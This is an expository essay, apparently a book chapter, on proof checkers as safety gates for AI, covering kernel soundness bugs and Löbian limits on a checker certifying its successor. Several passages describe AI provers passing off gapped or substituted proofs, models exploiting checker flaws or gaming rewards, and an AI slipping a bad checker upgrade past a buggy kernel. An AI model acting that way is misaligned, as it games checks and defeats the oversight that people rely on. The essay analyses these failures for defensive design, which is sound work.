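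An LCF-style system doesn't have to record its steps, so an outsider may have nothing to recheck. The stricter de Bruijn criterion requires a system to produce complete proofs that a small independent program can check, so someone who distrusts the system can write their own checker. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath project in the late 1960s. Lean and Rocq (known as Coq until 2025) both store complete proofs. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, sees one pattern in all these systems, in which an untrusted front end produces evidence and a small trusted checker validates it.

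Proof checkers vary greatly in size. Metamath has essentially one rule, which substitutes expressions for variables in statements already proved, and a complete checker takes about 350 lines of Python. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference and about 400 lines of OCaml. Lean's official kernel has several thousand lines of C++, and Rocq's has tens of thousands of lines of OCaml. The bigger kernels keep proofs short by doing more at each step. They run programs, compare complicated types and check that recursive definitions terminate. Only Metamath and HOL Light match the "few hundred lines" in the case for guaranteed-safe AI, but many of the AI-written proofs of 2026 are in Lean.

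### What is left to trust

Even with a perfect division of labour, people who rely on a checked proof still have to trust several things:

- The axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and users can add others. Lean also inserts a placeholder axiom wherever a proof has a gap. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced a solution to a competition problem that compiled and did not contain the word "sorry", which normally marks a gap. The list of axioms behind it included the placeholder, so the model had not proved the theorem.
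- The kernel's code.
- The compiler and the runtime, which manages memory while a program runs. *Who watches the watchers* describes a memory fault in the runtime of every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it.
- The hardware. A stray electrical fault can turn a "no" into a "yes", although checking the proof again on another machine makes this very unlikely.
- The reading of the statement. A person has to decide that the formal sentence means what everybody thinks it means.

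The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives a similar list for its most careful procedure, adding the sandbox that confines the proof writer's code and the tool that connects the parts.

### Bugs that nobody meets by accident

Rocq's developers publish a list of the critical bugs found since version 8.0. Debian's copy from version 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, lists 49 fixed bugs and six open ones. Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in the machinery that evaluates and compares expressions. One of them confused different cases of a type with more than 256 cases. Another occurred because translating names into OCaml could make True and False the same.

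Some of these errors lasted for years. A change on 23 May 2006 introduced a mistake in the rules for what a proof may conclude by going through cases. Maxime Dénès, one of the developers, found it, and it was fixed in January 2014. Developers found most of the bugs. Enrico Tassi found one by running coqchk, Rocq's separate checker, on a large mathematical library, but other bugs affected coqchk too.

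New bugs still appear in these programs. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* describes one, present from version 8.20 until Rocq 9.2.0, that let the kernel accept certain recursive definitions that never finish. A proof that may call itself forever can "prove" anything, like the theorem that infinitely many mathematicians accepted on their advisors' word. VulnCheck's *rocq prover through universe checking state desynchronised after module close* describes another. If a user switched off a consistency check inside one section of a file, the kernel left it off after the section ended.

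The developers' list rates many bugs by how likely someone is to trigger them by mistake, and one entry gives the risk as "unprobable by chance". This is the right way to judge a bug when users are honest, because a mathematician with a faulty proof isn't searching for the rare faulty text that a kernel would accept. A bug can therefore remain in the code for eight years and do no harm.

But a long record of honest use doesn't show that the kernel is sound. "No text makes this kernel accept a proof of 0 = 1" is a Π<sub>1</sub> statement, so a single counterexample would refute it, but checking finitely many texts without finding one doesn't prove it. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) makes the same point about software security, where a program can pass any finite list of tests and still have an exploitable flaw.

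Testing can at least search for the bad texts on purpose. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for programs that run inside the Linux operating system. Its developers altered certificates about 64 million times and gave each one to both their own checker, which they had proved correct, and an older unverified one. Their own checker never crashed. The older one had several bugs, and a 180-byte certificate was enough to cause a fault in the operating system.

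### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In the late 1990s, Robert Pollack asked in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* what a reader should conclude when a computer reports that a proof is valid. A small independent checker can settle whether a text proves a formal statement. But someone still has to read the statement and every definition it uses, and decide what it means. If they misread it, the proof won't establish what they think it does.

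The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Lean's flexible syntax also allows a user to redefine the whole numbers, so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, therefore includes statements of famous theorems and conjectures that its maintainers have checked.

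The pump's gate has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer defines Safe(x) and accidentally writes "at some minute" instead of "at every minute". The tank starts at 50, so every setting counts as safe, and the AI can supply a valid proof for switching at 88 that any checker would accept.

AI makes such mistakes harder to notice because it can produce the statement as well as the proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes language models that rewrite a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that AI tools in code editors may change the statements of theorems and the definitions behind them. If the gate writes Safe(x) itself, the AI cannot substitute a different statement, but the gate cannot correct an error in its own definition of Safe.

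Specialists also make specification errors. CE Labs, which develops verified cryptographic software, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a bitter dispute with CE Labs, replied that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification of an encryption method. A proof can't catch errors in the specification because it shows only that the code matches the specification.

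Two programs can also read the same text differently. In the system that *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes, AI agents built the checkers and tested them for the mistakes the agents could think of, and every test passed. Independent reviewers then examined the rules for interpreting the input, and four of six reviews found serious faults. In the last of these four, a reviewer wrote a symbol that the trusted reader and the checker's parser split up differently, so the system certified a false claim.

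### A tireless proof writer

AI systems now write formal proofs faster than people can read them. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 published about 700 manuscripts, many with Lean versions. The same month, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both proofs came with Lean versions.

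Kang and Kim prove that when a checker accepts a candidate from such a system, the answer is correct, however the system found it. Their result assumes that the checker computes exactly what it is supposed to. If a kernel also accepts a few texts that are not proofs, a better proposer will find them sooner. Training can make this worse, because when developers reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, exploiting a flaw in the kernel gets the same reward as doing the mathematics.

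In the summer of 2026, several people used AI to search Lean's kernel for such flaws. The manual's release notes, from *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) to *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), record what they found. The results involve Comparator, which checks a proof from an untrusted source against a statement from a trusted one, and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

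| Fix released | Found by | Fault in the official system | Did other checks help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel accepted certain definitions with stray variables in them | Yes, comparator blocks the attack |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped part of a definition | Comparator with the official kernel did not; an up-to-date nanoda did |
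| 21 August | OpenAI's internal models | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes, nanoda rejects the false proofs |
| 21 August | OpenAI's internal models | The kernel misjudged whether certain expressions were propositions | No, nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | OpenAI's internal models | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Yes, kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

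Each fault allowed a proof of a contradiction. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) fixed three more soundness bugs. Some of the attacks required the proof writer to run its own code in the same process as the kernel, which Lean users already knew was unsafe. Others worked even when the finished proof arrived as plain data.

The flaw fixed on 28 July became famous because Kumar used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar published his disproof on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the fault in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When one type of data occurs inside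 another, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. Some parts of the original could be missing from the helper, and the kernel never checked those parts, so an attacker could hide an illegal expression in them.

The disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. According to de Moura, nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey had just fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs by design, hiding from the official kernel an expression that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs came to light so close together, but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

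*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, instead blames "shared architectural blind spots" for the failure of both checkers. De Moura's account is more specific and fits the fact that an updated nanoda rejects the proof. But the polemic's explanation does fit the bug with propositions, which the official kernel and nanoda shared. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page says that lean4lean, another checker, derives directly from the official kernel and probably has some of the same bugs. Lean's developers believe, however, that the proposition bug did not affect lean4lean.

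A second checker therefore gives less protection against an attacker than against honest mistakes. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their errors are unrelated, an honest mistake gets past both only once in a trillion. But an attacker chooses its proof deliberately, and needs only one that exploits a flaw in each checker, as the Collatz disproof did. More checkers still help, because the attacker has to find a flaw in every one and exploit them all in the same proof.

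Flaws outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short "proof" that Lean's editor marked as checked. The security firm found the flaw while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. It was in a function that cuts up strings, and it would have fooled anyone who trusted the editor's check marks.

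### What the communities changed

An older post in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Lean's discussion forum, showed how a few lines of code could add a false theorem without sending it to the kernel. It noted that "we don't usually use Lean proofs in adversarial situations". The Lean Language Reference now separates honest proofs, whose writers may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose writers try to deceive the system, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

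To guard against malicious proofs, the manual recommends comparator. The user first writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and has a kernel outside the sandbox check it from the beginning. Finally, it confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file. Lean's *Comparator* page describes an option to also run nanoda. Comparator resembles the pump's gate, which writes its own statement and examines only a finished text.

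The developers also strengthened the kernel. According to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), it now checks the rules it generates, and it won't compute with numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, so that a short proof can't overwhelm it. Bugs in Rocq now appear in public registers of security vulnerabilities, alongside flaws in web browsers and operating systems.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests proof checkers against each other. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers and variants, and 97 invalid proofs to test them on. Fifteen, including the official kernel, rejected all 97. Twelve rejected some, failed to process the others and accepted none. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Many of the tests come from known attacks, so a perfect score mainly shows that a checker resists those attacks. The arena also makes it practical to use several checkers. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes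 of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest checker needs about one minute.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two researchers, Max and Thomas, bet $256 in September 2026 on whether this will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of expert attention. He argues that training reliably produces models that cheat, and he is unsure whether OpenAI's models found all their bugs because they were asked to or found some while gaming a reward. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that investigators would catch a flawed proof in time. An attack on the kernel has to pass through an exported file that cannot run code, and experts can examine that file in many ways. For example, Lean immediately rejects the trick definition from the Collatz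 disproof when someone writes it as ordinary source code.

Thomas may well win, but his argument should do little to reassure people who rely on an automatic gate. His defence works because experts become suspicious of a surprising proof and have time to study it. A pump certificate is not surprising, nobody discusses it on a forum, and the gate releases the setting as soon as the checker accepts the certificate, so one bad certificate is enough to release an unsafe setting. Ciliberto and colleagues assume "sound checking" for their Airlock, and any Lean kernel with one of these bugs did not meet that assumption.

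A gate's designers have an advantage over mathematicians because they can choose what kinds of proof to accept. The pump's certificate needs only induction and a little arithmetic, not the complicated types behind the Collatz disproof. The gate could require proofs in a language as simple as Metamath's, run three or four unrelated checkers of a few hundred lines each, and reject any proof that any of them rejects. The proofs would be much longer, but the AI would write them. For a claim about thousands of lines of software, this approach might be too slow, and people would be tempted to go back to a larger kernel.

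They would also have to keep that kernel up to date. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers published five releases that fixed soundness bugs. A gate that stayed on its June version would have kept accepting false proofs that anyone could look up. Installing every update would have meant replacing the gate's "fixed" verifier five times in eight weeks, and each time someone would have had to decide that the new version deserved more trust than the old one.

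## Can a proof checker approve its own replacement?

A proof checker is a program, and T can express claims about programs. The pump's checker could therefore check a proof that a new checker is reliable, just as it checks a proof that a setting is safe. Whether Löb's theorem prevents this depends on the change the engineers want. They may want faster code for the same logic, a checker that accepts shortcuts for long stretches of old proof, or one with stronger axioms.

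### Faster code for the same logic

Let C<sub>0</sub> be the old checker, which accepts exactly the T-proofs. The new checker, C<sub>1</sub>, saves time by remembering lines it has already checked. Before C<sub>1</sub> takes over, the gate demands a proof in T of this claim:

For every text p and sentence φ, if C<sub>1</sub> accepts p as a proof of φ, then p is a T-proof of φ.

The claim is about how two programs compare, not about whether φ is true, so proving it requires no instance of the soundness schema. If C<sub>1</sub> recognised old lines by their first hundred characters, it would sometimes mistake a new line for an old one, and the claim would be false. If C<sub>1</sub> compares whole lines, proving the claim is ordinary software verification.

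The claim is Π<sub>1</sub> because a program can test it for any particular p and φ, so a consistent T proves it only if it is true. People who rely on the gate for pump settings already believe that T is consistent, so they need no further belief to rely on the gate for this upgrade.

Repairing a soundness bug is harder, because the buggy checker examines the upgrade proof. An AI that knows the bug could use it to get a bad replacement approved. A false upgrade certificate would do more damage than a false pump certificate, which releases one bad setting, because it installs a checker that may release any setting from then on. Fixing C<sub>0</sub> afterwards doesn't help, because C<sub>0</sub> is no longer running. Engineers installing a bug fix should therefore have unrelated checkers examine the upgrade proof as well.

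### Shortcuts that expand into old proofs

Simple checkers need very long proofs. Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa deals with this by replacing its own checker ten times. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, of which the first 800 define a checker that accepts only primitive steps. A "switch" command installs a new checker once the current one has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim:

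If the new checker accepts a text x as a proof of a sentence, then the original checker accepts some text p as a proof of the same sentence.

For example, a one-step rule for going from "A or B" to "B or A" would be convenient, but Milawa doesn't have one. It has the axiom "not A, or A", and a rule that derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". When C is A, the second premise is the axiom, so the rule derives "B or A" from "A or B". For each shortcut like this, Davis wrote a function, called a builder, that produces the full version. He then proved that the builder's output is always a valid primitive proof with the right conclusion.

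The Level 2 checker has 26 new rules. The proof of its fidelity takes up 1.7 gigabytes because it can use only primitive steps. Later levels add rules for equality, case-splitting and rewriting, and the Level 11 checker can carry out a sequence of proof-search procedures as a single step. Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one proof of moderate difficulty. At Level 2 it contained 8.3 billion Lisp cells and took almost nine hours to check, compared with 27 million cells and under three minutes at Level 11. They could not build the Level 1 version, even with more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

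Milawa's checkers verify only the levels above them, so Davis and Myreen verified the first level in HOL4, a separate proof assistant with a stronger logic. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows this logic, and that the Lisp system beneath it runs the kernel correctly, down to the processor's instructions. They still had to trust HOL4, their model of the processor, and a small C program that handles memory, input and output.

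Fidelity doesn't guarantee that a replacement is useful. As Davis and Myreen remark, installing a checker that rejects everything would be perfectly safe. But no further upgrades would be possible, because the checker would reject their proofs too. Engineers should therefore also ask for a proof that the new checker accepts everything the old one did, as Milawa's higher levels do.

Because the fidelity claim is worded as "for every x there is a p", it isn't Π<sub>1</sub>, and a consistent theory can prove it even when it is false. Let U be the theory from the alarm example, which adds the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent T. U certifies only safe pump settings, but it also proves that U is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a U-proof. So U proves the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts any text as a proof of anything. A gate that used U could install this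 checker and then release the setting that switches the pump at 88.

The engineers can prevent this by naming the builder and giving it a time limit: "if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then the builder turns x into a T-proof of φ within a specified number of steps". This version is Π<sub>1</sub>. It requires little more than Davis's proofs already contained, since they used builders.

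### Why trust does not run out

Milawa's page at Kookamara justifies the sequence informally. We trust checker A, which we use to verify B, which we use to verify C, so our trust in A carries over to the rest. A1 and its successors tried something similar and lost a level of trust at every step. To see whether checkers do better, let C<sub>n</sub> be the checker after n upgrades and b<sub>n</sub> its builder, with a time limit. Let F(n) be this claim:

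For every text x and sentence φ, if C<sub>n</sub> accepts x as a proof of φ, then b<sub>n</sub> turns x into a T-proof of φ.

The gate installs C<sub>n+1</sub> only when C<sub>n</sub> accepts a proof of F(n+1). Every one of these claims refers to the original logic, T, whichever checker is running. Now assume Con(T):

1. F(0) is true, because C<sub>0</sub> accepts only T-proofs and b<sub>0</sub> can leave them as they are.
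2. Suppose that F(n) is true and that C<sub>n</sub> accepts a text as a proof of F(n+1).
3. By F(n), this text expands into a T-proof of F(n+1), so T proves F(n+1).
4. F(n+1) is Π<sub>1</sub> and T is consistent, so F(n+1) is true.
5. By induction, F(n) is true for every checker that the gate ever installs.

Every certificate that any of these checkers accepts therefore stands for a T-proof, and every pump setting the gate releases is safe in the world model. Trusting the thousandth checker requires the same assumption as trusting the first, namely Con(T). The rest of the argument uses only ordinary arithmetic and induction, so T + Con(T) can prove, before the first upgrade, that the whole chain will be faithful.

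T alone can't prove in advance that only faithful checkers will ever be installed. Once an upgrade proof exists, the engineers can run it through the builders to get a T-proof of F(n+1), if they have room to store it. But consider­ing all future upgrades at once includes the checker that accepts everything. T can disprove that checker's fidelity claim, because the builder would have to produce a T-proof of 0 = 1, and a short calculation shows that it doesn't. If T also proved that only faithful checkers are ever installed, it would prove that this false claim has no T-proof. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T would then have proved Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out if T is consistent.

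Checkers do better than the agents did because a checker only has to establish that a T-proof exists. People outside the system infer from provability that the statement is true, and the upgrades don't replace those people. But no checker in the chain, however fast, can certify anything that T doesn't prove.

### Stronger axioms

Engineers may eventually need a certificate for something that T does not prove, and will then want a theory T′ that adds axioms to T. The fidelity claim is then false, because T′ proves some statements that T does not. For pump settings, it would be enough to know that T′ is consistent. But T can prove that any contradiction in T would also be a contradiction in T′, so if T proved Con(T′), it would also prove Con(T).

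In some cases T can prove that the new axioms add no risk of inconsistency. Gödel showed in the 1930s that if ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the axiom of choice, and even Peano arithmetic can prove this. Anyone who believes Con(ZF) can accept that upgrade without believing anything new. But if T′ is consistent and proves Con(T), T cannot prove "if T is consistent, so is T′". If it could, T′ would prove this conditional too, and therefore its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So people have to assume Con(T′) themselves, and make a new assumption at every such upgrade.

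Adding a true axiom to a consistent theory can make it inconsistent. The theory U is consistent, so Con(U) is true, but U proves the negation of Con(U), so adding Con(U) to U produces a contradiction. Someone who keeps strengthening a theory by adding its consistency as an axiom therefore needs a stronger assumption than the consistency of the original axioms.

### Proof assistants that examine themselves

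In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to study HOL Light's own kernel. The kernel's logic, higher-order logic or HOL, can't prove Con(HOL) if it is consistent. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, proved two results close to it:

- HOL proves Con(HOL) if it has one more axiom, which supplies a large enough universe of sets to contain a model of HOL. Standard set theory proves that such a universe exists.
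- Without any new axiom, HOL proves the consistency of HOL minus its axiom of infinity, the axiom that an infinite collection exists.

Checking the weaker system in the second result is still useful, because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and such a bug produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. But Harrison's model of the kernel left out the rules for making definitions, and he translated the code into logic by hand, without an exact counterpart for some of its optimisations.

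A bug in HOL Light might also have caused it to accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had encountered elsewhere would appear in this proof, and a translation of the proof into Isabelle/HOL provided a second check. His first argument is sound for a proof he wrote himself, but much weaker for one from an AI that may have been searching for such a bug.

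*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, adds the missing rules for definitions and presents a verified kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. It separates the soundness of the rules from the consistency of the axioms. A rule is sound if its conclusion holds in every model where its premises hold. HOL can prove that its own rules are sound because this claim does not require a model to exist. Consistency does require a model, so for full HOL the paper assumes a suitable universe of sets, including an infinite set, and states this assumption in the theorem.

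They also proved that adding a definition is a safe upgrade, since any model of the old theory extends to a model of the new one. No such theorem holds for new axioms in general, so they had to treat HOL's three standard axioms one at a time.

Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a similar project called MetaCoq. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) wrote a checker for Coq's core language in Coq and proved it correct. Their main assumption is strong normalisation, which means that every computation on a well-formed expression eventually stops. The checker needs this property to decide whether two expressions are equal. Coq presumably cannot prove strong normalisation, because the property usually implies consistency (Roux, 2025, *Internal Proofs of Strong Normalization*). The usual argument is that a proof of a contradiction would compute down to a proof in simplest form,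 and no contradiction has such a proof.

In 2020 Sozeau and colleagues also assumed several facts about the typing rules that they were still proving. They describe the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base, so people who accept the theory no longer have to trust the checker's code. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to completeness, meaning that the checker also accepts everything the rules allow. Normalisation remains an axiom. The 2020 checker left out Coq's module system, and one of Rocq's recent bugs appeared when a module closed.

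Lean's official kernel has no such proof. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50% slower than the official one. Carneiro wants to use it to justify future changes to the kernel, but in 2024 he had only begun to verify it. He had previously published a proof that each expression in Lean has essentially one type, but the paper reports an error in one of the proof's lemmas and therefore lists the theorem as a conjecture. Lean's soundness can be proved without this conjecture, but the checker's correctness depends on some form of it.

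Carneiro's account also shows how easily changes to a proof checker's code can change its logic. He had proved an earlier version of Lean consistent, assuming standard set theory with some very large sets. Lean 4 kept a C++ kernel but added features for speed, including types of data nested inside other types, so the old proof no longer applied directly. Two years later, the Collatz disproof exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled nested types.

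### When an update can change the update rule

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If every version has to keep the same update mechanism, the designers need to establish only once that the proof checker works and that its logic proves only truths. The problem is harder if an update may contain any update mechanism, provided that someone proves the new version safe. The designers then have to infer "safe" from "provably safe" again at each update, as A1 and its successors did.

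Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a way to do this in HOL4, using strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by combining smaller sets or their sets of subsets. If a set of such a size exists, it can serve as a universe for all the mathematics in HOL, so whatever plain HOL proves is true. But trusting proofs that assume n of these cardinals requires assuming n + 1, so the strength of the first theory again limits the number of updates.

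Their solution, model polymorphism, replaces the particular number with a variable t, much as parametric polymorphism did with κ. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that, for every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v) holds.

1. Suppose there are t + 1 inaccessible cardinals. The largest provides a model of HOL that contains the other t.
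2. What HOL proves is true in this model, so Safe(t, v) is true there.
3. Safe(t, v) has the same meaning inside and outside the model, so v really is safe for t updates.
4. The current version is safe until it installs v, so it is safe for t + 1 updates.

The designers of v can use the same argument for its successor, so no particular number has to appear in the proofs. To conclude that the system is safe for every number of updates, people must assume that for every t, there are t inaccessible cardinals. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger but fairly common assumption in set theory.

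MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation ran into problems that were not obvious from the theory, mainly because of HOL's type variables. One of these variables stands for the universe of sets. If the statement to be trusted mentions that universe, the method requires the universe to be smaller than itself.

In Milawa, each new checker may accept only what the old one could have proved. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could instead accept a checker whose theorems are shown to be true, even if the old checker could not have proved them. That would allow stronger logics, but people would have to believe that the large cardinals exist. The pump's gate does not need that assumption as long as its fixed rule requires every certificate to expand into a T-proof. Amin, whose design lets even the gates change, lists the theory of such repeated reflection among the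 open questions.

### Does a limit on proof length help?

Let Con<sub>k</sub>(T) be the statement that no T-proof of at most k characters ends in a contradiction. A proof that checks every text of at most k characters one by one grows exponentially with k. In the 1980s the logician Pavel Pudlák found proofs whose length is only polynomial in k. T can define truth for sentences of at most k characters, though not for all its sentences, and can then prove that every line of a proof this short is true. The shortest proofs of Con<sub>k</sub>(T) still grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of k.

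If upgrades only bring faster code, a limit on the length of upgrade proofs lets T prove in advance that every later checker will be faithful, which it otherwise cannot do. Suppose the gate accepts upgrade proofs of at most a million characters. By Pudlák's method, T can prove that every Π<sub>1</sub> statement with a T-proof this short is true. This replaces Con(T) in the argument about F(n), and the proof then covers any number of upgrades.

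Upgrades that make proofs much shorter undermine the method. If each of ten upgrades makes proofs ten times shorter, a certificate of a million characters may correspond to a T-proof of 10<sup>16</sup> characters, which the guarantee about short T-proofs doesn't cover. Milawa's test proof, for example, shrank by a factor of about 300 between Level 2 and Level 11.

The engineers also can't leave the limit open and let T approve every limit at once. In 2016 Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let φ(k) be a claim about the number k, and let the limit f(k) grow faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose a single T-proof shows, for all large k, that φ(k) is true if it has a T-proof of at most f(k) characters. Then T also proves φ(k) for all large k. If T had such a proof when φ(k) is 0 = 1, T would therefore be inconsistent.

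Even with a fixed limit on proof length, T's proof that its own short theorems are true adds little for the gate's users. Users who doubt that T is consistent have no reason to trust that proof, and users who believe T is consistent can take Con(T) as an axiom and reach the same conclusion for proofs of any length. The proof would be more useful to an agent like A1, which has to justify its choices in T and has nobody outside to supply the axiom.

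## What happens when the output to be approved is a new AI?

Milawa's checkers only verify proofs, but a new AI acts in the world. How much we have to prove about the new AI depends on whether its actions must pass through the gate or it can act without approval.

### Behind the gate or on its own

Engineers can replace the AI that proposes pump settings without proving anything about the new one. The gate released the old AI's settings because of their certificates, and it will apply the same test to the new AI's settings. Dalrymple and colleagues attach their guarantee to a whole system, made up of an AI agent and other hardware and software. The gate's guarantee doesn't depend on the agent, so the proofs still hold when the agent changes. People may want to re-examine the world model, because a smarter AI is better at finding what the model omits.

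Now suppose the town builds a second tank of the same size across the valley. The AI proposes a design, N, for a new AI that will run the pump there with no connection to the town's gate. Safe(N) means that nothing N ever does will take the valley tank outside its limits. A formal proof of this has to cover all of N's possible inputs, and the world model has to cover all of N's relevant future effects. If N can build further AIs, these effects include the effects of what those AIs do.

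N is meant to find settings that nobody has thought of yet. If it were a fixed switching rule instead, a certificate like the original one would be enough.

### A gate that refuses its own copy

Suppose N consists of an untrusted proposer and an exact copy of the town's gate, with the same theory T, the same world model and the same definition of Safe(x). The copy controls the only wire to the pump. Anyone who trusts the town's gate has equally good logical reasons to trust the copy. The town's gate will still not release N.

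The gate requires a T-proof of Safe(N). By reading N's code, T can prove that every setting N adopts has a proof of safety:

N adopts x → □Safe(x).

To conclude Safe(N) from this, T would have to prove □Safe(x) → Safe(x) for every x. A consistent T can't prove this about the town's own gate or the copy. N's untrusted proposer might submit any text, so a proof of Safe(N) would have to show that no text is a T-proof that switching at 88 is safe, and showing that would establish Con(T).

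The AI can't solve this by searching longer, because the proof doesn't exist. The town's gate corresponds to A1 in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, and N corresponds to A0. Keeping the verifier outside the AI doesn't help when the verifier has to check another verifier.

If both gates limit the length of the proofs they accept, T can prove Safe(N), but the town's gate accepts that proof only if it is also within the limit.

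*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor. It proposes approximate trust instead, based on how the successor behaves in a simulation of limited length. This test always finishes and requires no soundness assumption. But it covers only what the successor did during the simulation, so it is closer to the testing at the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale than to the proofs near the top.

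### One more axiom

The town's gate could check proofs in T + Con(T) while N's gate still uses T. For Π<sub>1</sub> specifications such as the pump's, Con(T) implies every instance of □Safe(x) → Safe(x), so Safe(N) has a fairly short proof in T + Con(T).

But N's gate doesn't have the extra axiom, so it can't approve another AI like N. The method works for only one generation. A longer chain would use up one consistency axiom per generation, much as A1's descendants used up levels of trust. People also have to believe that T + Con(T) is consistent, which doesn't follow from Con(T).

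Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories, each proving the next consistent, would remove the limit on generations for specifications of this kind. Each generation's gate would then use a different theory, and people would have to trust that ZF is consistent.

### Successors that can only do harmless things

Suppose N's wire to the pump carries only whole-number switching points from 16 to 84, which are safe in any order. The argument for their safety doesn't involve proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. N can approve a successor with the same restriction, that successor can approve another, and so on indefinitely.

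The drawback is that N can never do anything its designers left off the list. For example, if the draw on market days never falls below 4, it is safe to switch at 86 on those days, since the volume then rises by at most 4 a minute. A gate that checks proofs could release that setting, but N's wire can't carry it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes this drawback more generally. An AI inside a monitor with a restricted language cannot make any decision that the language cannot express, and an AI that may change itself only in a few fixed ways loses some of its capacity to improve.

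A list of harmless acts is also much harder to write for an AI that gives advice or designs machines.

### Sending every act back

N could instead radio each proposed setting to the town and wait for the original gate to approve it. That puts N behind the gate again, so nobody has to prove anything about N. N's successors can use the same link, however many generations there are.

One practical drawback is that if the link fails, the last approved setting stays in force. This is acceptable for a tank, whose certificate covers all future minutes, but less so for a car in traffic. Another is that the link must carry more messages as the number of AIs grows. If a thousand stations each submit one setting a minute and each check takes a second, the town needs 17 gates to keep up.

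The engineers can build those 17 gates without a proof of Safe(N), because people who trust one gate can trust an identical one they install themselves. They could also drive across the valley, install a gate there and put N's proposer behind it. The hard case arises only when people want the gate to approve new systems without them, perhaps because AIs are building successors too quickly or too far away for engineers to install each gate.

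### Gated instead of safe

In 2013, a reader replying to an online walkthrough of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper proposed another solution. A1 would only need to show that A0 acts on proofs of safety in T and never builds an agent without the same restrictions, rather than show that A0's acts are safe.

To apply this to the valley, we can define Gated(N) by two conditions:

- Whenever N adopts a setting x, the text its gate has just accepted is a T-proof of Safe(x).
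- Whenever N switches on another AI, M, the text its gate has just accepted is a T-proof of Gated(M).

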